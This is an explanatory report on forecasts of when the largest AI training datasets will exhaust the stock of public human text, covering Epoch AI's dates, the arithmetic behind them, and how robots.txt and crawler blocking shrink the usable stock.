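The compute-based method assumes that developers use additional compute to train on more human text. This was nearly true when Epoch built its first forecast, but it has become less true since late 2024, when companies began putting large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. In this later stage of training, a model attempts problems and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to successful attempts. The model generates its own training text, and people supply only the problems and a way to check the solutions.

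Epoch AI gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which trained its R1 model in this way. The training used, by one estimate, tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems and solutions, and the model generated trillions of tokens in the process, or roughly 100,000 for each human one. The report also cites a 2025 essay by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which claims that companies might soon use as much compute after pretraining as during it. The report concludes that the growth of human-written datasets may slow.

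C in the formula should therefore include only pretraining compute. If a developer with 5 × 10^25 FLOP spends half of it on reinforcement learning, the compute-optimal dataset falls from 13 trillion tokens to 9 trillion. If it spends nine tenths, the dataset falls to 4 trillion. As with overtraining, a constant share changes the level of demand but not its growth rate. Growth does slow while pretraining's share is falling. If total compute grows 4.5-fold a year and pretraining's share drops from all of it to half over two years, datasets grow about 1.8-fold a year over that period instead of 2.1-fold.

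Evidence from 2026 on where the compute goes is indirect, and comes mostly from an exchange between two companies about whether pretraining loss could serve as a common limit on AI development. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws, objected that the loss misses what happens in training after pretraining. He noted that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 against 149. Most of the difference between these models must have come from that later training, which used little human text. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its capabilities index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and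 noted that the change roughly coincided with the companies' growing emphasis on reinforcement learning.

Pretraining has not stalled, however. In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on code it had held out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other training methods are mostly "harnessing" an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, a company can't move all of its compute to reinforcement learning and keep improving its models.

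Loss can fall faster without training text growing faster. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, having only finite text adds about 0.03 to the loss of a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. More text of the same kind could therefore hardly have lowered the loss of OpenAI's models by 0.156 in a year, though the comparison is rough because the formula describes general text and OpenAI measured its models on code. Larger models, better methods and better-chosen text are likelier causes.

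Anthropic's figures are also some evidence that total compute is a poor guide to how much text a run uses. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reported a statement by Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP each, including some that advanced the frontier. If training compute grew 4 to 5 times a year from 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024, the largest run of 2026 would take around 10^27. A compute-optimal model trained with 10^26 FLOP would use at most 18 trillion tokens, and one trained with 10^27 would use 58 trillion. Anthropic evidently reached the frontier with much less compute than the projection assumes, but another company may have trained a model at the scale of the trend, and the exhaustion date depends on the largest run by any company.

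The 18 trillion would be an upper limit only if Claude were a conventional model that followed the Chinchilla rule. The formula underestimates how much text mixture-of-experts models train on, the opposite of its error with reinforcement learning. The compute for each token depends only on the parameters that the model uses for it, so a developer can train on far more text with the same compute. Qwen3-235B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters and uses 22 billion of them at a time. Epoch AI lists it with 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP and 36 trillion tokens, nine times the 4 trillion that the formula gives for that much compute. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two other Chinese models of this type, trained on four to five times as much text as the formula gives, while the conventional Llama 3.1 405B trained on 1.4 times as much.

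At Qwen3's ratio of tokens to compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP would use about 160 trillion tokens. Mixture-of-experts models could therefore more than offset the effect of reinforcement learning on the demand for text. However, some of the text in such datasets may be machine-written, and a developer that runs out of good text can use the compute to train a model with more active parameters instead.

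A third change is in how long companies are willing to train. Part of the growth in compute has come from longer runs. Epoch AI examined 38 of the largest language models published since 2020 and found that training time had grown about 1.4 times a year. This growth can't continue for long, because chips and algorithms improve while a run is under way. A company that trains for years will finish later, and with a worse model, than a rival that waited and started with better chips and methods. Epoch estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and that the largest runs will reach this limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

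If training time then stopped growing and no other source of compute growth replaced it, compute would grow by a factor of 2.9 to 3.6 a year instead of 4 to 5, and compute-optimal datasets would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 instead of 2 to 2.2. Developers could compensate by buying more chips or by spreading a run over several data centres. The slowdown may also have begun well before the nine-month limit, since Epoch AI cites reports from 2025 that the largest runs had settled at around two months.

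## Turning stock and demand into a date

Once forecasters have an effective stock and a growth rate for datasets, one line of algebra gives a date. Suppose the largest dataset today holds D₀ tokens and grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years it holds D₀ × 10^(gt) tokens. Setting that equal to the effective stock S and taking logarithms gives the number of years left:

t = log₁₀(S / D₀) / g.

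The numerator is the gap between the stock and the largest dataset, measured in orders of magnitude, and g is how much of the gap closes each year. If the stock is 100 times the largest dataset, the gap is 2. Datasets growing by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year would close it in four years.

Epoch used a simulation instead of this rule. The simulation repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random from a range and records when demand meets the stock. But the rule comes close to the middle of the simulated results and makes it easy to see how each input affects the date.

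### The 2024 forecast by hand

The indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens. If a fifth of that is good enough to train on, the middle of Epoch's range, 102 trillion remain. Training on this text repeatedly is equivalent to having 3 to 5 times as much text, or roughly 300 to 500 trillion tokens, with a midpoint of 400 trillion. The largest training dataset disclosed as of April 2024 was Llama 3's, with 15 trillion tokens.

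The gap between 15 trillion and 400 trillion is 1.43 orders of magnitude. Datasets growing by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year would close it in 3.75 years. Counting from April 2024, that is January 2028. Equivalently, the gap is 4.7 doublings, which take 45 months at 9.5 months each.

Villalobos and colleagues started from a rounder figure, 10 trillion tokens, which they considered typical of the largest datasets at the time. With that starting point, the rule gives a date of mid-2028.

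The stock also grows, though slowly. If it grows by s orders of magnitude a year, the gap closes at g − s instead of g. Epoch estimates that the web grows by 0 to 10 per cent a year, so s is at most 0.04, compared with 0.38 for datasets. The forecasters estimate the effective stock at about 300 trillion tokens in 2024 and about 400 trillion when datasets catch up with it, so the calculation with 400 trillion already allows for growth. Starting from 300 trillion and adding 5 per cent a year gives a date of late 2027.

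They also considered the possibility that they had badly underestimated the web's growth. If the web grew by 20 per cent a year instead of 10, the stock would be 0.4 orders of magnitude larger after a decade, which is about as much as datasets grow in a single year.

The exhaustion date depends on the logarithm of the stock, so large errors in the stock cause only small errors in the date. Doubling the stock delays exhaustion by the time datasets take to double, which is 9.5 months at Epoch's central rate. A stock ten times as large delays it by only 2.6 years.

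### What the 2022 forecast gave

In November 2022, Villalobos and colleagues published separate dates for high-quality text, low-quality text and images. They gave each kind of data two dates, one from extending the past growth of datasets and one from projected computing power. The dates are in decimal years, so 2024.5 is the middle of 2024, and the ranges are 90 per cent intervals.

| Stock | From the historical trend | From projected compute |
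|---|---|---|
| High-quality text | 2024.5 (2023.5 to 2025.7) | 2024.1 (2023.2 to 2025.3) |
| Low-quality text | 2032.4 (2028.4 to 2039.2) | 2040.5 (2034.6 to 2048.9) |
| Images | 2046 (2037 to 2062.8) | 2038.8 (2032 to 2049.8) |

The forecasters had spent less time on images and advised readers to treat their estimates of the image stock as lower bounds.

The intervals are wider for later exhaustion dates. On the historical trend, the interval is about two years wide for high-quality text and almost eleven for low-quality text. An error in the growth rate builds up every year until the stock runs out, so it affects a forecast ten years out much more than a forecast two years out.

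The written summaries of these results give different dates. For low-quality text, the paper's web summary gives an exhaustion date between 2030 and 2050, the conclusion gives 2030 to 2040, and the two intervals in the table together run from 2028 to 2049. For high-quality text, the web summary has "before 2026" and the conclusion "by 2026". Both phrases describe the late end of the range, so a reader who saw only the headline would have come away with 2026 instead of the median, 2024.

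The rule also gives a later date than the table. The central estimate of high-quality text was 9 trillion words, the largest dataset held 2 trillion, and datasets were growing by 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Closing the gap of 0.65 orders of magnitude would take 2.9 years from the middle of 2022, which gives a date of about mid-2025, a year after the published median. The rule would give mid-2024 only if the starting dataset were about 3.1 trillion words or the stock were 5.7 trillion. Mid-2025 is inside the published interval, but close to its end.

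### What the 2024 forecast gave

The June 2024 revision replaced the two kinds of text with a single effective stock. Villalobos and colleagues estimated it at 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Their median forecast is that the largest training dataset will match this stock in 2028, with an 80 per cent interval from 2026 to 2032.

These dates come from combining the historical trend with a compute-based projection for models that follow the Chinchilla rule. The forecasters also ran the compute-based projection separately for different degrees of overtraining. In those projections, datasets reach the size of the stock near 2030 with almost no overtraining, in 2027 if developers overtrain by 5 times, and in 2025 if they overtrain by 100 times.

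The effect of overtraining therefore depends on the starting point. Overtraining by 5 times brings the date forward by one year from the combined median of 2028, but by about three years from the compute-based projection alone. The paper's text is less precise than the chart. The date for overtrained models is "slightly earlier" in the abstract and "one or two years earlier" in the conclusion, although the 100-fold case is three years before the median.

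The press mostly reported the interval. Fortune (2024) wrote that technology companies would exhaust the supply "by roughly the turn of the decade", sometime between 2026 and 2032. The turn of the decade is a fair reading of the range but is about two years later than the median. In the same article, Besiroglu compared the situation to a "literal gold rush" that uses up a finite resource.

### Why the date moved from 2024 to 2028

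Epoch attributes the change to the larger supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues say that filtered web pages increased the stock fivefold and that repeated training passes increased it by a further factor of 2 to 5. Together, these factors raise the 2022 estimate of 10 trillion tokens to between 100 and 250 trillion, somewhat short of the new estimate of 300 trillion. The forecast's central inputs instead imply a tenfold increase from filtered web text and about a threefold increase from repetition.

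This explanation covers only supply. The estimated stock rose about thirtyfold, and at the growth rate Epoch used in 2022, datasets would have needed more than six years to grow that much. The forecast moved by only four years because Epoch also raised its estimate of how fast datasets grow. The table applies the years-left rule to Epoch's inputs, changing one at a time. The breakdown in years is calculated from the rule, and Epoch did not publish it.

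| Change | Date by the rule | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs of 2022 | Mid-2025 | |
| Stock rises from 11 trillion tokens to 300 trillion | Summer 2031 | 6.2 years later |
| Growth rises from 0.23 to 0.38 orders of magnitude a year | Start of 2028 | 3.6 years earlier |
| Count from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 | Late 2027 | 0.3 years earlier |
| Stock grows to 400 trillion by the exhaustion date | January 2028 | 0.3 years later |

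The total shift in the table is 2.6 years. The published medians differ by more because the rule gives a date for the 2022 forecast that is a year later than Epoch's.

The order of the steps affects how much each seems to contribute. If the growth rate changes first, it brings the 2022 date forward by only about a year, because the gap was still small. The larger stock then adds less than four years, since datasets are already growing at the faster rate. In either order, faster demand cancels a large part of the delay from the larger stock.

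In the 2022 forecast, datasets growing at the historical rate would have reached the stock of low-quality text in 2032.4, about ten years after the forecast. At 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, datasets would grow about 180-fold in that time, which implies a low-quality stock of around 370 trillion words, or 460 trillion tokens. This rough estimate is close to the effective stock of 2024. At the new growth rate, datasets would grow by the same factor in six years and reach that stock in 2028.

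The stock of text that Epoch expected developers to exhaust in 2028 was about as large as the stock it had called low-quality in 2022. The new date was four years later than the old one for high-quality text, but four years earlier than the old one for low-quality text. Epoch's summary includes only the first comparison, which is reasonable if filtered web pages are as good as books and papers. For a reader who doubts that, the second comparison is more relevant.

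### Restatements since June 2024

Two months after the revised forecast, Epoch AI published a wider study of what might stop training runs from growing before 2030. It covers electrical power, chip manufacturing, data, and the delays in passing signals between chips. For text, the study starts from about 500 trillion tokens on the indexed web, 30 times the size of the largest known dataset. It estimates that training runs will reach the "data wall" for text around 2029 if training compute keeps growing fourfold each year.

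The rule gives the same result. At that rate of compute growth, compute-optimal datasets double each year, which is 0.30 orders of magnitude. Growing from 15 trillion to 500 trillion tokens is an increase of 1.52 orders of magnitude, so it takes about five years. The calculation uses the raw token count without adjusting for quality or repetition, but the two adjustments nearly cancel, since filtering leaves a fifth of the text and repetition makes that text worth about four times as much. The date is a year later than the June median mainly because this calculation uses only the slower, compute-based growth.

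The August study also counted images and video. It converted each image and each second of video into 22 tokens and estimated that together they would add about 400 trillion tokens. After allowing for uncertainty about quality, repetition and the conversion, it estimated a stock of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion effective tokens by 2030. If datasets grow by 0.30 orders of magnitude a year, they would reach the bottom of that range in 2029 and the top around 2035. The study calls data the most uncertain of the four limits, and the conversion from pictures to tokens is one reason. Chameleon, one of the models it cites, uses 1,024 tokens for an image, while other encoders use only 32.

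In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* kept the same range for public human text, 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens. It found that, on current trends, the largest training runs could use all of it before 2030, especially if developers overtrain. It doesn't give a median year, but its growth rate of 2.7 times a year implies one. Datasets growing that fast from Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would reach 400 trillion in the second half of 2027. They would reach the ends of the range, 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion, in early 2026 and the middle of 2028.

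The report nevertheless expects training runs to keep growing until 2030. If video, images and audio increase the public stock 10 times or more, datasets growing 2.7 times a year would take another 2.3 years to reach it, moving the date from 2027 to the end of 2029. The report also expects machine-written text to add to the supply. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or some 36 trillion a year, more than twice the size of Llama 3's dataset.

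By spring 2026, no newer date had replaced the June 2024 forecast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, still gave Epoch's range of 2026 to 2032.

| Published | What runs out | Date |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | High-quality text | 2024 |
| November 2022 | Low-quality text | 2032 or 2040 |
| June 2024 | Effective stock of the indexed web | 2028 (2026 to 2032) |
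| June 2024 | The same, with 5 times overtraining | 2027 |
| June 2024 | The same, with 100 times overtraining | 2025 |
| August 2024 | 500 trillion tokens of web text | About 2029 |
| September 2025 | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens of public human text | Before 2030 |

### Which input matters most

The next table varies one input at a time, holding the others at their central values, to show where the uncertainty comes from. The starting case is a stock of 400 trillion tokens, a dataset of 15 trillion tokens in April 2024 and growth of 0.38 a year. For overtraining, the starting case is the compute-based projection, with 13 trillion tokens and growth of 0.325 a year, because the historical trend already includes some overtraining.

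| Input | Range | Exhaustion date | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtraining | 100 times to none | Late 2025 to late 2028 | 3.1 years |
| Effective stock | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens | Mid-2026 to early 2029 | 2.6 years |
| Growth of datasets | 0.48 to 0.27 a year | Spring 2027 to summer 2029 | 2.3 years |
| Overtraining, moderate | 5 times to none | Late 2027 to late 2028 | 1.1 years |
| Largest dataset in April 2024 | 15 to 10 trillion tokens | January to mid-2028 | 0.5 years |
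| Growth of the stock, from 300 trillion | 0 to 10 per cent a year | Late 2027 to early 2028 | 0.4 years |

Overtraining ranks first only because the table includes the 100-fold case. That case is the most extreme profit-maximising policy that Epoch worked out, and it was not a probability estimate. Llama 3's overtraining factor of 11 moves the date by 1.6 years, less than the spread from either the stock or the growth rate.

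The stock affects the forecast date a little more than the growth rate does. The gap would be slightly wider if both ranges used the same confidence level, because the stock's range is a 90 per cent interval and the growth rate's is a 95 per cent interval.

The growth rate matters less as the gap between demand and the stock shrinks, because its effect on the date is proportional to the gap. The effect of an error in the stock doesn't depend on the gap. In April 2024 the gap was 1.4 orders of magnitude. When it has shrunk to 0.5, the same range of growth rates will move the date by only 0.8 years, while a tenfold uncertainty about the stock will still move it by 2.6 years. Tracking dataset growth will therefore remove much of the uncertainty about demand, but not the uncertainty about how much good text there is.

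The table covers only the indexed web. The whole web's 3,100 trillion tokens would be equivalent to about 2,500 trillion after the same filter and the same gain from repetition. Datasets growing at the historical rate would reach that size at the start of 2030, two years later than they would reach 400 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues separately estimated the amount of text on closed platforms and in private messages. For Facebook, they assumed 3 billion users who each write one post and five comments a month, or about 100 trillion tokens over ten years. They divided this by Facebook's 3.6 per cent share of web traffic to get 3,000 trillion tokens for all closed platforms. The same method gave 1,370 trillion starting from Twitter, 580 trillion from Instagram and 140 trillion from Reddit, so the estimate varies more than 20-fold with the platform chosen. The geometric mean of the four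 was 760 trillion.

For messaging, they used 100 billion messages a day on Meta's apps. They seem to have made a mistake in converting the average message of 5.66 words into 4.5 tokens, since at 0.8 words per token it should be about 7. Correcting this would raise their total for all text by about a fifth and move the date by two or three months.

Villalobos and colleagues estimated that non-public text could bring the raw stock to 3,000 trillion tokens and delay exhaustion by about a year and a half. They expected developers to gain less than this because training on private messages would seriously violate users' privacy, the writing is probably worse than ordinary web text, and rival companies own the platforms, so no single training run is likely to use text from all of them.

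### The mixture and its interval

The 2024 forecast combines the historical trend and the compute-based projection in an equal-weight mixture, so half of the simulated futures follow one projection and half follow the other. This keeps the extremes of both projections, which averaging their dataset sizes in each year would smooth out.

The weights hardly matter near the median. By the rule, the historical trend reaches 400 trillion tokens in early 2028 and the compute-based projection reaches it in late 2028, so any weighting gives a date between them. The weights matter more for later dates. An equal mixture of the two 2022 forecasts for low-quality text would have had a median in the mid-2030s, a period that was not the most likely under either method.

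The mixture may also explain much of the width of the published interval. If the stock and the growth rate are independent and each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the historical trend alone gives an 80 per cent interval of two and a half years, from about late 2026 to spring 2029. The published interval is six years wide, and much of the extra width is on the late side, where the compute-based projection slows down as spending approaches its limits.

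The interval is also lopsided, with two years before the median and four after it, partly because the growth rate is in the denominator. Raising the rate from 0.38 to 0.48 makes the date nine months earlier, while lowering it by about as much, to 0.27, makes the date a year and a half later.

An 80 per cent interval leaves a one-in-five chance of a date outside it even if the model is right, and it doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong. For example, the 2022 forecast's 90 per cent interval for high-quality text ended in 2025.7 on the historical trend. Less than two years later the same team had a median of 2028, because new experiments had changed its view of which text to count. More random sampling from the old inputs would not have produced that date. In 2022 the forecasters had already called the model uncertainty "very high" and described their assumptions about unchanged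 trends as unrealistic.

The 2024 interval is also conditional on datasets continuing to grow. The chance that developers will run out of text between 2026 and 2032 is 80 per cent only if they don't decide to stop enlarging their datasets first. Someone who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that they will stop should lower the probability for those years to 70 per cent of 80 per cent, or 56 per cent. Epoch hasn't estimated how likely this is, and without an estimate the forecast can't be turned into an unconditional probability.

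### Rival dates and objections

The main alternative to Epoch's date is the claim that the data has already run out, which Musk made in 2025 and Stanford HAI attributes to leading AI researchers. Those who say this have not usually published a calculation. Under the rule, Llama 3 would have exhausted the stock in April 2024 only if the effective stock were 15 trillion tokens. That is 3 per cent of the indexed web if models read the text once, or less than 1 per cent if repetition makes the text worth four times as much.

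Counting only the best pages has some basis, since the DCLM project kept only 1.6 per cent of its starting text. Someone who does this can accept Epoch's figures for the size of the web and the growth of datasets and still conclude that the good text ran out in 2024. The disagreement is about which pages a developer with a very large amount of computing would want, and such a developer has good reason to accept more of them than DCLM did.

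Another objection, from Stanford HAI, is that discussions of data availability often overlook a shift from collecting more text towards improving existing datasets. It cites Olmo 3.1 Think, an open model with 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, whose developers concentrated on removing duplicates and choosing good text. Stanford HAI reports that the model is comparable on several tests to Grok 4, which has about 3 trillion parameters.

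Calling Olmo 3 "comparable" to Grok 4 is generous, since the report's chart shows Olmo 3 scoring 78 per cent on a 2025 American high-school mathematics competition and Grok 4 about 93. Mathematics results also depend heavily on training after pretraining. Still, if developers did come to prefer better text to more text, the historical trend would overstate demand. If datasets grew at half the historical rate, they would take seven and a half years to reach 400 trillion tokens, which would move the date to late 2031, almost at the end of Epoch's interval.

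Villalobos and colleagues made a related criticism of their own method in 2022, warning that extending the historical trend was likely to mislead because it rested on an exceptional increase in computing power over the previous decade.

The calculation also treats all good tokens as interchangeable. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues conceded that the right data depends on the skills a developer wants in a model, and suggested that forecasters identify the valuable skills and look for gaps in the data that teaches them. A single date averages over developers with different needs. One that needs more text on an uncommon programming language may run short long before 2028, while one that needs only general fluency in English may have had enough text years ago.

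A deeper problem is that the forecast extrapolates behaviour that should change as the date approaches. As the largest datasets near the size of the stock, the remaining pages become worse and harder to collect, and developers gain more by spending their money elsewhere. Villalobos and colleagues thought that developers would probably adopt other sources of data before they exhausted public text. If so, the amount of human text in the largest dataset would grow more slowly as it neared the stock, and might level off somewhat below it.

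## Correcting for sites that close themselves to crawlers

The forecasts count text whether or not its owners let AI companies collect it. Epoch's estimate starts from the pages that search engines list, and a site can stay in search results while refusing AI crawlers, the programs that automatically visit pages and copy them for training. Many sites have done so since 2023. A developer that respects these refusals cannot train on the full effective stock and will run out of text sooner.

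### How a site refuses

Site owners usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a small text file they publish on the site. Each entry names a crawler and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. GPTBot collects training text for OpenAI, ClaudeBot for Anthropic, and CCBot fetches pages for Common Crawl. The convention dates from 1994 and depends on cooperation, since a crawler can ignore the file.

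Site owners can also forbid crawling or AI training in their terms of service. Terms can set finer conditions than robots.txt, such as allowing only non-commercial use, but most crawlers never read them. The terms are mainly useful as grounds for a lawsuit.

Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal* that copyright holders in the European Union can exclude their work from data mining if they do so "by machine-readable means", and that the AI Act requires companies offering general-purpose models to respect these exclusions.

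Blocking at the network level works without the crawler's cooperation. Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors, can recognise a crawler and drop its requests before they reach the site. This fails only when a crawler passes for an ordinary visitor. Logins and paywalls keep out any crawler without an account.

Several groups are trying to make robots.txt more precise. Cloudflare's Content Signals, introduced in September 2025, let a site owner allow search and refuse training in a single line. Really Simple Licensing (RSL), which a group of web companies and publishers launched the same month, adds licence terms and prices. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, began work in 2025 on a common vocabulary for such preferences. Crawlers can still ignore all of these requests.

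### Consent in Crisis

The most detailed measurement of how much text these refusals cover comes from *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Data Provenance Initiative, an auditing group that Shayne Longpre leads. The study examined 14,000 web domains that supplied the open training collections C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 of them came from merging lists of the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each collection. The other 10,000 were a random sample of the domains that appear in all three.

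"Consent in Crisis" used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to recover each site's robots.txt and terms of service for every month from January 2016 to April 2024. It counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one of the organisations tracked in the study, which included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and Common Crawl.

| Share of tokens that robots.txt restricts | About a year earlier | April 2024 |
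|---|---|---|
| All of C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma | About 1% | 5 to 7% |
| Their largest sources | Under 3% | 20 to 33% |
| News sites among the largest sources | 3% | Nearly 45% |

In April 2024, crawling restrictions covered just over 5 per cent of C4 as a whole and 28 per cent of its largest sources. Restrictions began to rise soon after OpenAI and Google published names that site owners could list in robots.txt to refuse AI training. Large sites refused far more often than small ones, as 26.5 per cent of the top 2,000 domains had a restrictive robots.txt, against 3.4 per cent of a random sample.

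These shares count a site as closed if it blocks even one organisation, so they overstate what any single developer loses. Among C4's largest sources, sites holding 25.9 per cent of the tokens blocked OpenAI. The share was 13.3 per cent for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 9.8 per cent for Google's AI training and 4.1 per cent for Meta. However, the count leaves out sites that close only some of their pages.

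Some of the differences in how often sites block each company's crawlers are accidental. Site owners have to list every crawler by name, and many list only the famous ones. Longpre and colleagues found that 4.5 per cent of sites blocked two names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own but did not block its actual crawler, ClaudeBot.

Terms of service restrict much more text, about 45 per cent of C4. That figure includes terms that forbid all automated crawling, and terms that mention generative AI became common only in 2024. It therefore measures how much text a court might let owners withhold, and is a poor guide to how many owners have decided against AI training.

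### Counts from 2025 and 2026

Longpre and colleagues projected that by April 2025 robots.txt would restrict another 2 to 4 per cent of all tokens, and another 7 to 11 per cent of tokens from the largest sources. Later audits cover different sets of sites, so they cannot directly test the projection, but they confirm that refusals are concentrated among large sites and news sites.

In *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025), Bouchaud and Ramaciotti examined the million most popular sites and found GPTBot fully blocked on 10.6 per cent of them and Google's search crawler blocked on 4.0 per cent. *Is Misinformation More Open* (2025) reports that, among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 per cent of reputable sites blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 per cent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys robots.txt therefore loses a larger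 share of reputable news sites than of misinformation sites.

Lawenda's audit, published in November 2026, covers ordinary websites. In October he crawled every Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domain in recent Common Crawl lists and reached about 3.4 million sites. Only 1.3 per cent refused AI training, ranging from 0.70 per cent in Germany to 3.82 per cent in the Czech Republic. Under 0.1 per cent of sites in each country refused AI training or data mining in their terms of service. These figures count sites rather than text, and a news archive holds much more text than a plumber's home page.

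Lists taken from Common Crawl leave out some refusals, because a site that has always blocked its crawler never appears in them. To estimate how many, Lawenda drew 10,000 domains at random from the Slovak registry. He found that 4.3 per cent of the reachable ones refused, and he estimates that these lists miss about a third of Slovak refusals.

Lawenda also traced who had written each refusal. In the Czech Republic, 78 per cent came from the default settings of web platforms, mostly those of a company that hosts online shops. On platforms that refuse by default, between 60 and 95 per cent of sites refuse, compared with at most 2.1 per cent on platforms where owners must switch the refusal on. The share of the web closed to AI training thus depends heavily on a few companies' defaults, and it can change suddenly.

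Cloudflare has more influence than any other company over whether sites close themselves to crawlers. More than 20 per cent of the web sits behind its network, according to *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear). In July 2024 Cloudflare introduced a one-click block on AI crawlers, and a year later it reported that more than a million customers had switched it on. In July 2025 it began blocking training crawlers by default on new domains. By that September, 3.8 million domains used its ready-made robots.txt to refuse training (Cloudflare, 2025).

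Cloudflare changed its rules again in 2026. *Your site, your rules* (Lee and Becker, 2026) announced that from 15 September new domains would by default block training crawlers only on pages with advertisements. Cloudflare also planned to block Google's, Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers on sites that refuse training, because each company uses one crawler for both search and AI. This would have removed many sites from search results. *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company instead added a setting that blocks training crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. The setting still lets the three search companies fetch pages, but with a robots.txt request not to train on them, which Microsoft plans to honour from early 2027. The strictest setting now blocks all three companies' crawlers, including for search.

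According to Rijo, 17 per cent of Cloudflare's sites block AI training. If Cloudflare serves a fifth of the web, that is about 3.4 per cent of all sites, close to the rate in Longpre's random sample and within Lawenda's range. Some of these blocks operate only in Cloudflare's network, so audits of robots.txt cannot detect them.

### Whether crawlers obey

A site's refusal to be crawled shrinks the stock of text only for developers that obey it or cannot get around it. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) changed the robots.txt rules on their university's websites and tracked 130 self-identified bots for 40 days. They report in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* that fewer bots complied with stricter rules, and that AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

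The evidence on training crawlers is more favourable. *Is Misinformation More Open* summarises one study as finding that the major AI crawlers generally respect robots.txt, and another as finding moderate compliance. Some of the apparent violations in the second study came from programs using a known crawler's name. Longpre and colleagues could not confirm accusations that several AI developers had bypassed publishers' refusals. They thought the companies might be treating pages fetched for training differently from pages fetched to answer a user's question.

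Companies disagree about whether robots.txt rules apply to visits triggered by a user's request. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026) quotes OpenAI's position that the rules "may not apply" when the request comes from a ChatGPT user, whereas Anthropic makes no such exception. This difference affects the size of training sets only if a company keeps the pages and later trains on them.

Weiss and colleagues report that 52 per cent of crawler requests on Cloudflare's network were for AI training in June 2026, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025. Cloudflare sells tools for blocking these crawlers, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but its count of requests is probably the best available. More requests do not necessarily mean more text, since crawlers return to the same pages many times.

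### What obeying costs a model

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical*, measured how respecting refusals affects the model trained on the remaining text. They started from FineWeb-Edu, the collection of educational pages, and dropped every page whose site, as of January 2025, refused all crawlers or any of eleven AI crawlers. This removed 8 per cent of the tokens. They trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 billion tokens each, one on the full collection and the other on the reduced version.

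On ten tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5 per cent and the one trained on permitted text averaged 42.8. The second model's lead comes from one test, WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to. The first model scored 52.2 per cent on it and the second 57.5, while guessing would score 50. Without WinoGrande, the averages are 41.4 for the first model and 41.1 for the second. With only one training run of each kind, both differences are too small to mean much.

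Fan and colleagues also removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, which cut about another 4 per cent of the tokens. Scores hardly changed, even on questions about current affairs, perhaps because other sites often republish news. In the full collection, 0.354 per cent of documents shared a run of 50 words with a New York Times article. After the researchers removed all sites that refuse crawlers, the share was still 0.267 per cent.

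Specialist knowledge suffered more. Medical sites such as WebMD and the journal publisher BioMed Central make up much of the blocked text. The researchers trained a model on 1.6 trillion permitted tokens, then continued for another 100 billion with or without the blocked medical pages. The model scored 63.0 per cent with those pages and 61.4 without them on questions about biomedical research, and 46.9 with them and 44.5 without them on claims about health and science. In a shorter version of the experiment, adding the pages raised one of these scores by 0.6 points and lowered the other by 0.4, so the loss is real but not well measured. Models trained only on permitted text were also worse at recalling facts from tables and lists, and at resisting false statements.

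The experiment measures the effect of the blocked text's quality much more than the effect of its quantity. Both of the models trained on 100 billion tokens drew on a collection more than ten times as large, so neither was short of text. But a developer near the exhaustion date would have no other text to replace the missing 8 per cent. Fan and colleagues also caution that models this small may not be able to learn much of the specialist material, so a large model could lose more without it.

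### Converting lost text into lost time

The years-left rule turns these shares into dates. If a developer loses a fraction f of the stock, the exhaustion date moves forward by

log₁₀(1 / (1 − f)) / g

years, where g is the growth of datasets, 0.38 orders of magnitude a year at Epoch's central rate.

| Share of the stock lost | What the share corresponds to | Exhaustion comes earlier by |
|---|---|---|
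| 5% | All of C4, by robots.txt, April 2024 | 3 weeks |
| 8% | FineWeb-Edu, by robots.txt, January 2025 | 5 weeks |
| 28% | C4's largest sources, by robots.txt | 4.5 months |
| 45% | All of C4, by terms of service | 8 months |
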